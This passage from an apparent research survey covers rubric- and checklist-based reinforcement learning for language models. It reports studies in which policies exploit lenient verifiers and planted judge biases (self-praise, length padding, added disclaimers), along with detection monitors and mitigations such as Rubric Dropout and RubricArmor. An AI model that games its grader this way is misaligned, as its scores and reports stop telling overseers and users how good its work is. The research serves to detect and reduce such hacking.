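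This can't explain the loss of 1.26 points on prompts that a model passed both before and after training. Before training, the model had already met the same constraints with better answers, as with the Python function. The way these prompts were selected doesn't explain the loss either, because CALIF's models changed by only +0.01 when compared with their starting points in the same way.

The evidence is less clear for prompts that a model passed only after training. Quality on these fell by 2.05 points with IF-RLVR and by 0.28 with CALIF. In one example, the user wants definitions of four musical forms in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B wrote the definitions but left out the markers. IF-RLVR's model wrote the markers and the four names without any definitions. CALIF's model wrote both the markers and the definitions, so meeting the constraint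 did not require leaving out content here. But IF-RLVR's models passed more prompts, probably including harder ones, so the two averages cover different prompts, and part of the 2.05-point drop may be unavoidable with any method.

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested constraints that should barely affect an answer's quality, such as avoiding commas or the word "the". They asked seven instruction-tuned models 40 ordinary questions. A model judge compared the answers with and without the constraint side by side, and rated the constrained ones between 17% and 48% less comprehensive. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answer was which, found similar losses for the three models they assessed, so the effect doesn't depend on using a model as the judge.

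The researchers then had three of the models answer freely first and rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". Answers written under the constraint from the start had kept 13% to 52% of their normal length, depending on the model, while the rewritten answers kept 59% to 96%. The models could evidently write long answers under these constraints but usually didn't. The rewriting prompt explicitly asked for a comprehensive answer, which may explain some of the difference.

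*The Format Tax* (2026) found something similar for formats such as JSON. Accuracy often fell when the prompt asked for the format, even if nothing forced the model to comply. Letting the model reason first and format the answer afterwards reversed the loss.

These results weaken the objection, but they also complicate the case against constraint rewards. Instruction-tuned models showed a consistent loss when told to avoid commas, while models without instruction tuning did not. The affected models included older ones such as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, released before Tülu 3 popularised this kind of reward. Ordinary instruction tuning therefore seems to make models prone to thin answers whenever a prompt restricts their wording, and IF-RLVR makes the tendency worse. Both probably contribute to the drop in leading models' quality when a constraint is added, but nobody outside the companies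 can determine how much each contributes.

The way a judge rates answers also affects how large the loss appears. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured a 3.5% drop when a judge scored each answer separately and a 23% drop when the same judge saw both answers together. Yoon and colleagues' judges scored answers separately, so their figures may understate the loss from added constraints. People could find out how much of the loss is unavoidable by writing the best answer they can under each IFBench constraint and having the same judges rate it.

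## Separating grading errors from missing criteria

When RLCF's policy earned high scores for describing an answer instead of writing it, the judge may have graded the responses incorrectly, or the checklist may have lacked an item requiring the answer itself. A more accurate judge would help with the first problem but not the second.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To find grading errors, they had the training verifier and three stronger judges grade the same answers against the same rubrics. They also had the stronger judges compare answers both with and without the rubric to find missing criteria.

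### Four training runs in medicine and science

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of generated rubrics, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marked as met. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its verdicts did not affect training.

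Hardly any of these prompts resemble Maya's email, but the reward has the same form as a checklist score, and some of the criteria look like constraints. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints a RubricHub rubric for a question that asks only for the age range in which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric's 16 criteria include requirements for a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and for the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

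Mahmoud and colleagues analysed rubrics with about 26 criteria each, while most checklists in *Soft-SVeRL* had five to eight items. A model can earn more easy points on a longer list, and a false claim matters more in medical advice than in most emails, so the damage may be smaller with ordinary instructions.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can combine real progress with growing errors. Every 25 training steps, the team therefore looked only at criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit. For criterion *k* on prompt *i*, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the verifier credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel judges reject it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that the panel rejects:

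$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

If the verifier newly credits four equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject one of them, the rate is 25%. A credit that only two judges reject doesn't count as an error.

| Domain | Training verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
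| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The higher starting rate in science fits the weak verifier's error pattern. On the untrained model's answers, 19.8% of the verifier's science verdicts wrongly passed a criterion, compared with 10.3% in medicine. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

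Training with the weak verifier brought real gains at first. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, the policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. The run with the strong verifier finished at 31.6%. Part of the rise in the exploitation rate may come from this slowdown, because the rate is a share and goes up when real gains shrink, even if the number of false credits per step stays the same.

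The panel is also an imperfect standard. The team compared the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2, and the panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its 15–21% disagreement with the panel may be legitimate. The evidence of grading errors is stronger for GPT-4o-mini, though its gap to the panel is much narrower when both are compared with experts.

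### Three recurring grading errors

The researchers collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 read the explanations on both sides and described how the verifier had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Nearly all the errors fell into three types, which were about equally common. The examples here illustrate them with Maya's email.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
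| Passing a criterion that is only partly met | 36.0% | The item asks for an invitation to lunch on Friday, and the email never names the day. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The item asks for the time twice, and the email gives "12:30" once and ends with "See you then". |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The item asks for an invitation to the lunch, and the email only says that Maya is leaving. |

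The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were almost the same. These proportions also stayed stable during training, so the policy seems to have found more errors of the same types to exploit, rather than new types.

The verifier often gave partial credit despite instructions in the grading prompt to fail any criterion with an unmet part. RLCF's rule that each item should test one thing would remove many opportunities for this error before grading starts. Checking the criteria one at a time may help less, since agreement changed by less than 1.5 points when the team tried this on the medical comparison with experts.

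### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric *C* in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The same policy then scored each answer twice, with the rubric in view and without it. With ℓ as the average log-probability per token, as in CALIF, the self-internalization gap is the mean difference:

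$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\ell(y;x)-\ell(y;x,C)\big]$$

The gap is normally negative because answers written for the rubric are more probable when the rubric is visible. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric.

The rubric-guided answers make a good target because the untrained model can already write them. With the medical rubric in its prompt, that model scored 0.75 with the panel, whereas the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. When a policy starts to gain points from grading errors, the answers it writes without the rubric stop becoming more like the rubric-guided ones.

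In all four runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical run with the weak verifier, both peaked at step 250, which would have been the right time to stop. The training reward didn't peak until near the end.

The signal can't reveal a missing criterion, because the rubric defines its target. In the strong-verifier runs, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric had come to prefer the untrained model.

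### Judges with and without the rubric

The panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical prompts from the run with the strong verifier. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the judges favoured the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The reverse happened on eight.

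The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Before training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

Answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The judges had no rubric for the particular question, but they had general instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises the habit that training had produced, so judges with a more neutral prompt might have favoured the untrained model less often.

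Comparing all four runs gives a rough idea of how much each cause matters. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Better grading therefore removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science. The remaining decline is an upper estimate of how much the rubrics themselves lowered the rating, because the strong verifier still made some errors.

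Results from other domains are more favourable to rubric training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared models before and after training on summed criteria. In medicine, both usually preferred the untrained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and almost always did so in writing. Drafting an email is closer to the writing tasks than to medical advice, so the 78.4% probably overstates the risk for ordinary instructions.

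### Criteria that reward including something

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the remaining decline to what the rubrics measure. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% depends on avoiding something, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria." A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but can't list every way it could be misleading or tedious.

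The policy improved on the inclusion criteria, which carried most of the weight. It satisfied 42.5% of them after training, up from 27.6%, while its score on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

The team acknowledges that the evidence for this explanation is correlational. For the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. But the team did not do a run with a different balance of criteria to test whether quality recovered.

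The team also points to HealthBench, where inclusion has 76.1% of the weight and training lowered the overall rating by only 0.24. This smaller decline is weak support for the explanation, because the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who gave the rating didn't see them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the explanation more directly, because grouping the medical criteria produced a gain without added prohibitions. Cutting answer length by 42% recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain that loss, though it may explain much of the fall in conciseness.

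Both accounts could be partly right. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has the judge set a new weight for each avoidance criterion. The penalty for violating one should be at least as large as what the answer could gain by adding content. The new weights can strengthen a prohibition already on the list, but they can't add a missing one.

An incomplete rubric can still teach a policy something useful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites an experiment in which reversing the criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did much less harm.

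### CHERRL and planted biases

In a normal training run, nobody knows in advance which of the judge's weaknesses the policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a weakness themselves. In their system, CHERRL, one judge grades the answer against its rubric and another looks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The training reward is

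$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers can follow the clean score separately and see when the two diverge. They trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, the instruction-following data from VerIF, and on HealthBench, with one of four planted preferences each time. The policy exploited the preference in six of the eight settings. It did not find the bonus for kindly phrases on VerInstruct or the bonus for a fixed format on HealthBench.

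The table gives the step at which the hacking began, meaning that the two scores had separated and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. The last column gives the score on Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others.

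| Training data | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Kindly phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
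| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a preference sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. Ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with the quality, and the bonus reinforces it further. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, leaving both models below their untrained scores of 31.7 and 42.8. RIFL's developers added criteria against the same habit after their policy picked it up without a planted bonus. A short test run might miss a habit that appears only after 450 steps.

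A general benchmark could also fail to reveal the self-praise. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the clean run.

The team also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, without access to the clean score. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, and narrows down when it became common. The best version detected all six cases, with a combined error of 120 steps, at about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read samples from 16 fixed checkpoints missed three of the six. But awarding half a point for a single feature is a much cruder flaw than most judges have, and Wang and colleagues tested only one small policy. CHERRL also provides little evidence about missing criteria, because its clean score comes from the rubric.

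### Rubric Dropout

A policy can reliably exploit a poorly graded criterion because the criterion counts at every training step. Rubric Dropout hides a random subset of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% to 50% of them, and draws a new subset at each step. All answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

Hiding criteria doesn't change which answers the reward favours on average. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion *k* minus the group's average verdict, and let *u* be the weighted sum of these differences, which is the answer's lead before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being hidden, the new lead *u′* satisfies

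$$\mathbb{E}[u']=(1-f)\,u \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u']=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose a group has five answers, all weights are 1 and *f* is 0.5. An answer that is the only one to pass a single criterion leads by 0.8. So does an answer that passes four criteria, each passed by four of the five answers. Dropout gives the first lead a variance of 0.16 and the second a variance of 0.04, so the signal is noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as a proven mechanism. Dropout also adds just as much noise when an answer earns its lead without a trick, such as when only one draft invites colleagues to the lunch.

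They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policies on two other benchmarks. The table gives average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600, and the ordinary run's best score at any point.

| Policy and test | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden | Peak without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
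| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout improved late scores by up to three points in medicine and seven in science, though nearly all of these results come from single runs. Every late score with dropout is still below the peak without it, so dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, and the self-internalization gap might show when to stop.

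Hiding 60% of the medical criteria lowered the 8B model's score to 27.7, probably because too little of the rubric remained. POW3R, which like DIVA gives more weight to criteria with varied verdicts, scored even lower, at 27.0. Because POW3R is a different method, this result doesn't show whether DIVA has the same weakness.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one may stay active when the other is hidden. If half of the criteria are hidden independently, both members of a pair are hidden only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout.

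The method can do less with a short checklist. It always keeps at least three criteria, so it could hide only one of the four items on Maya's list. It also can't add a fifth item about invented facts.

### RubricArmor

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find missing criteria before training starts. For each rubric, a model writes a bad answer that should pass every criterion. For Maya's email, the model might write the draft in which she leaves for a competitor. A verifier checks that the answer passes, and a judge that can't see the criteria checks that the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

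In the paper's example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, and the revised one also catches the false location.

The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Grading with RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics generated directly from the prompt. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer, and to 72.80% when it wrote answers without deliberate flaws.

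The rubrics hardly grew, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.36 to 4.66. Most repairs must therefore have reworded or replaced existing criteria. Making a checklist more robust evidently doesn't require a long list of prohibitions.

For the training test, the researchers generated rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts and trained three Qwen models with each method's rubrics. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by small margins. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the next best method. The researchers regard RubricArmor's lead after correcting for length and style as indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

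It also reports gains on HealthBench-Hard for all three models. These gains are less convincing evidence against hacking, because Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-verifier model also improved on HealthBench, even though judges without a rubric preferred its untrained version.

The same language model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect that it can't recognise will probably stay in the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for one such kind of defect, using 169 tasks that push a model towards a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. An honest answer has to admit the conflict or gap in the evidence. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, the best rubric generator had a failure rate of 36%. Rubrics that followed the benchmark's record of permitted and prohibited claims had no failures.

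## What users want but do not list

The rubrics that never failed on *ImpossibleRubrics* followed a written record of what an answer could and could not claim. Nobody keeps such a record for an ordinary prompt, so whoever writes a checklist has to infer what the user wants from a few sentences. Passing every item shows that an answer serves the user only if the list covers everything that matters to this user, each item matches what the user meant, and each "yes" is correct.

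A good answer can also fail the checklist because the judge makes a mistake or an item asks for something the user doesn't need. RLCF's definition of an acceptable answer assumes that none of this happens, but it easily could with Maya's email.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Something is missing from the list | The prompt doesn't say where the lunch is, so no item asks. An email that names a made-up restaurant passes. |
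| An item changes the user's meaning | A model turns "keep the tone warm" into "Does the email express affection for Maya?" A gushing email that would embarrass her passes. |
| A check is wrong | A program finds "12:30" twice, but one of them is in "Please reply by 12:30 on Thursday". |
| An item is unnecessary | A model adds "Does the email thank Maya for her work?" A good, short invitation fails. |

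The missing restaurant is hard for any automatic check to judge. The most useful email may well include "[restaurant]" for the user to fill in, though IFDecorator's rules might count that as a shortcut. If the colleagues already know where to go, the user would want neither a name nor a placeholder.

### The tiramisu recipe

Sometimes checklist items conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. Suppose the first item on the checklist is that a home cook could follow the recipe, and the second is that every word is different. An ordinary recipe passes only the first item, and a string of unrelated ingredients passes only the second. An all-or-nothing reward gives both answers 0, and an averaged reward gives both 0.5.

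A developer would have to know why the user set the rule to choose between them. Someone who wants dessert tonight would prefer the full recipe, with a note that it breaks the rule, while someone playing a word game would want the rule kept. Weights could determine which item takes priority, but in RLCF a model sets them from the prompt and some sample answers, so it has to infer the user's reason.

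The conflict isn't absolute, either. This recipe repeats no word: "Whisk four yolks with 100g sugar, fold in 500g mascarpone, dip ladyfingers into cold espresso, layer both, chill overnight, dust cocoa." An experienced cook could use it, but a beginner would probably need more help. So whether it passes the first item depends on the cook's experience, which the prompt doesn't specify.

### The constraints that real users write

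Hardly anyone asks for a recipe like that. Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built *WildIFEval* from prompts that users had typed on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, to find out what people ask for. They used GPT-4o to split each prompt into its constraints. The dataset has 7,523 tasks and 24,731 different constraints, with an average of 3.25 per task.

The researchers sorted the constraints into eight types: things to include or avoid, focus, length, format, style, persona, quality, and edits to an existing text. The first two, which concern content, are the most common. A program can check for a required word, but it can rarely check whether an answer emphasises the right thing. IF-RLVR's constraints therefore cover only a small part of what users ask for.

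Users also set exact limits, and models met length constraints least reliably. Many of the failures involved exact counts, such as a script of 300 words. Some of these may be the judge's errors, because the judge was a language model and language models count badly. A user who asks for 300 words may also be happy with 310.

Splitting a prompt into constraints can change what it means. In one worked example given to GPT-4o, a user asks for a rap about AI and says that a catchy chorus would be cool. The resulting constraint is that the song "may have" one. A rap without a chorus doesn't violate that, but a judge that has to answer yes or no might well fail it. In another example, a sales manager wants a follow-up email with "high complexity and burstiness" that is also as brief as possible. Some tools for detecting AI text look for burstiness, meaning variation between sentences, so the manager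 may have wanted an email that didn't seem machine-written, which wouldn't appear on the list.

WildIFEval also leaves out many of the vaguest requests. It keeps only the 10% of prompts that a filtering model rated most likely to contain constraints. The filter also rejects any request that the assistant would need to clarify before answering, such as one from a user who has $100 and wants to make money with it quickly. The dataset is therefore good evidence about the constraints people write, but not about what they leave unsaid.

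### How often models guess the rest

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt doesn't state. They studied developers' prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They drew possible requirements from existing prompts, a model's suggestions and errors in models' answers. Three annotators then chose the ones they considered important, leaving 20 for each task. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

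A model counted as guessing an unstated requirement if at least 98% of its answers met it. Models did so in 41.1% of cases. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably guess more of these requirements, since the stronger models in the study did somewhat better.

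Developers were not good at judging which requirements to state. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when they weren't told about them. Performance on unstated requirements was also less stable. When a developer switched to another version of a model, it fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones.

Stating every requirement in the prompt isn't a reliable solution. Models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated only one, but with 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but many of the large drops had no obvious conflict behind them. A checklist used only for grading avoids this problem because the model being trained never sees it. Training could then teach the model to add weather warnings that nobody requested, but whoever wrote the checklist would still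 be guessing that users want them.

It also takes a lot of reading to notice that a requirement is missing. Suppose it is relevant to a share $p_r$ of answers, the model violates it in a share $p_v$ of those, and the reader notices a share $p_n$ of the violations. To find it with probability *p*, the reader needs

$$N=\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_r\,p_v\,p_n)}$$

answers. If the requirement is relevant to one answer in five, the model violates it half the time and the reader never misses a violation, then a 95% chance of finding it takes 29 answers. RLCF's candidate-based method uses only four. If each draft of Maya's email has a 10% chance of inventing a reason for her departure, there is only a 34% chance that at least one of the four does.

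### Do checklists bring judges closer to people?

In TICK (2024), Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues had a model write checklists directly from instructions. Furuhashi and colleagues cite it as evidence that such checklists bring judges' ratings closer to human ratings, but their own results are more mixed.

One study tested whether a judge should use a checklist only when its verdicts are inconsistent. The judge first graded each case ten times without a checklist, and used one if the verdicts varied too much. Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when the judge picked the better of two answers, but no significant difference when it rated one answer from 1 to 5.

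Disagreement among the human annotators may explain some of this, since a judge can't closely match people who rate differently from each other. The annotators agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but their ratings from 1 to 5 had a correlation of only 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones.

The researchers also read a sample of the checklist items that had made the judge agree more with people. About 60% of these covered a key part of the prompt, and about 30% covered something important that the prompt didn't mention. So a useful checklist also includes requirements that the instruction leaves out. GPT-4o did best with lists that name the expected content. For the derivative of 2*x*² + 5*x*, an item on such a list would be whether the response gives 4*x* + 5, while an item on a simpler list would be whether it applies the power rule correctly. The more specific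 item is easier to check, but if the model that writes it gets the derivative wrong, every correct response fails it.

Other studies compared verdicts on single items. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) did this for long research reports. Judges' yes/no verdicts matched people's with an F1 score of 0.72 to 0.76, at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people. Allowing a third verdict for partial credit lowered agreement by about 20 points. This counts somewhat against adding a "partial" label, though three labels always leave more room for disagreement than two.

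Judges can be too lenient or too strict. The weak verifier that Mahmoud and colleagues studied was too lenient, while *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes judges that were stricter than experts. These judges confirmed 89% to 98% of the failures experts had found, but also failed items the experts had passed, probably because the judges and experts treated partly satisfied items differently.

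In *Autorubric* (2026), two strong judges agreed on 78.5% of item verdicts. They agreed least on "nice-to-have" items, at 74.2%, so including these items may add noise to a reward.

However, getting judges to agree may not help the user. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method that clarifies rubric wording without human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper, faster kind of judge was wrong on the same cases as language models. A majority vote can't correct a misreading that all the judges share, though it can correct occasional slips.

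### The case for explicit lists

Users often mean exactly what they write. If an online form accepts 80 words, an 85-word answer is useless, however well it reads. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, point out that it is crucial for agents to follow the long system prompts and detailed tool specifications they work under. A program that expects a certain field in the agent's output will fail without it. Second-guessing the user is also risky. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can set aside the conventions of their training when an instruction requires otherwise.

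A single overall grade also misses things. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, training on such a grade did worse than training on checklists with the same judge. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) compared several rewards on 1,500 everyday prompts, with training starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
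|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Single grade from a judge | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Rubrics written by a model | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| People's rubrics and RLCF's universal requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| People's rubrics and items added during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human-written rubrics beat the single grade on all three measures, but model-written ones did worse than the single grade on plain AlpacaEval, so the advantage of a rubric depends partly on who writes it. Neither kind of fixed rubric improved the length-corrected score, so longer answers may account for much of the gain in the first column.

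Another advantage is that people can read a list and correct it, whereas a reward model's low score doesn't show what to fix. But bad items can be hard to spot. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked two models which version was better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 72%, 40% and 38% of the time when it compared the rubrics, and 84%, 91% and 73% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version. The other model also did much better with answers. People might read rubrics more carefully than these models did, but they too might judge an item better after seeing its effect on an answer.

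The same paper tests whether each item is necessary by comparing two answers. A model writes the best answer it can that violates the item, then edits that answer to satisfy it. If a judge doesn't prefer the edited version, the item is removed. In one example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed item requires at least two separate reasoning steps. An answer can point out that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve the answer, so the item is unnecessary.

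Removing the relevant part from an answer that satisfies the item would be a less reliable test. Here it would leave only "Answer: (C)", which looks worse and makes the item seem necessary. The method requires an item to pass both tests but relies on a judge's preference, not the user's. A judge may well prefer an invitation that thanks Maya for her work, even if this user wanted to save the thanks for a speech.

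### Asking the user and editing the list

The most direct way to learn what users want but do not list is to ask them. *Overcoming RLHF* (2024) proposes a prompt that encourages a chatbot to ask a clarifying question when a request leaves too much open. A second method learns from past conversations which prompt to use at each point.

Training on a checklist could discourage clarifying questions. "Which restaurant is it?" is a sensible reply to the request for Maya's email, but it fails the first item because it isn't an invitation. A developer would need to exempt useful questions or grade the answer that follows them. Questions also take the user's time, and here a finished draft with a placeholder for the restaurant might be quicker.

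The user could also edit the checklist, for example by deleting the item about thanking Maya and adding one about the restaurant. This is practical for an email that somebody is writing now, but much harder for RLCF's 130,000 training prompts, because the people who wrote them are no longer there to ask. People also can't always state their criteria in advance. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* describes experts' criteria as often tacit and undocumented, and infers them from comments people have left on drafts.

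Follow-up messages are another source of requirements that users did not list at first. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* found that developers often had to prompt a coding tool again because they had trouble conveying what they wanted. Yu, Liu and colleagues note in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* that users' implicit intent is spread across the turns of a conversation. A reply such as "Don't mention her new job" states the missing item directly. RLCF's training data excluded conversations longer than two turns, which removed many corrections of this kind.

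### Adding items during training

OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, starts with a rubric written by people and adds criteria during training without further human input. At each training step, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A model looks for differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria per prompt, which count towards the reward along with the original ones.

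This raised the AlpacaEval score from 46.4% to 55.0% and the length-corrected score from 28.0% to 30.4%. Comparing with the starting model instead of the previous version gave 54.0% and 31.5%. Pairs also worked better than single answers, which gave 48.1% and 29.4%. RLCF's universal requirement, which is fixed and so can't cover every habit a policy develops, helped on two of the three measures in the table but lowered the uncorrected AlpacaEval score. OnlineRubrics beat it on all three.

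The researchers also give a mathematical reason for adding items. Let $g_U$ be the policy update under the user's true criteria and $g_R$ the update under the current rubric. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}\;\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missing}}|w_k|$$

The square root measures how strongly the answers' log-probabilities respond to changes in the policy. The sum adds up the weights of the criteria missing from the rubric, so each true criterion that the method finds lowers the limit. The formula accounts only for missing items, because it assumes that every listed item belongs there and has the right weight and a correct verdict. Adding an item that the user doesn't need could make the update worse. Rezaei and colleagues describe the method as a step towards the true list, not a full recovery of it.

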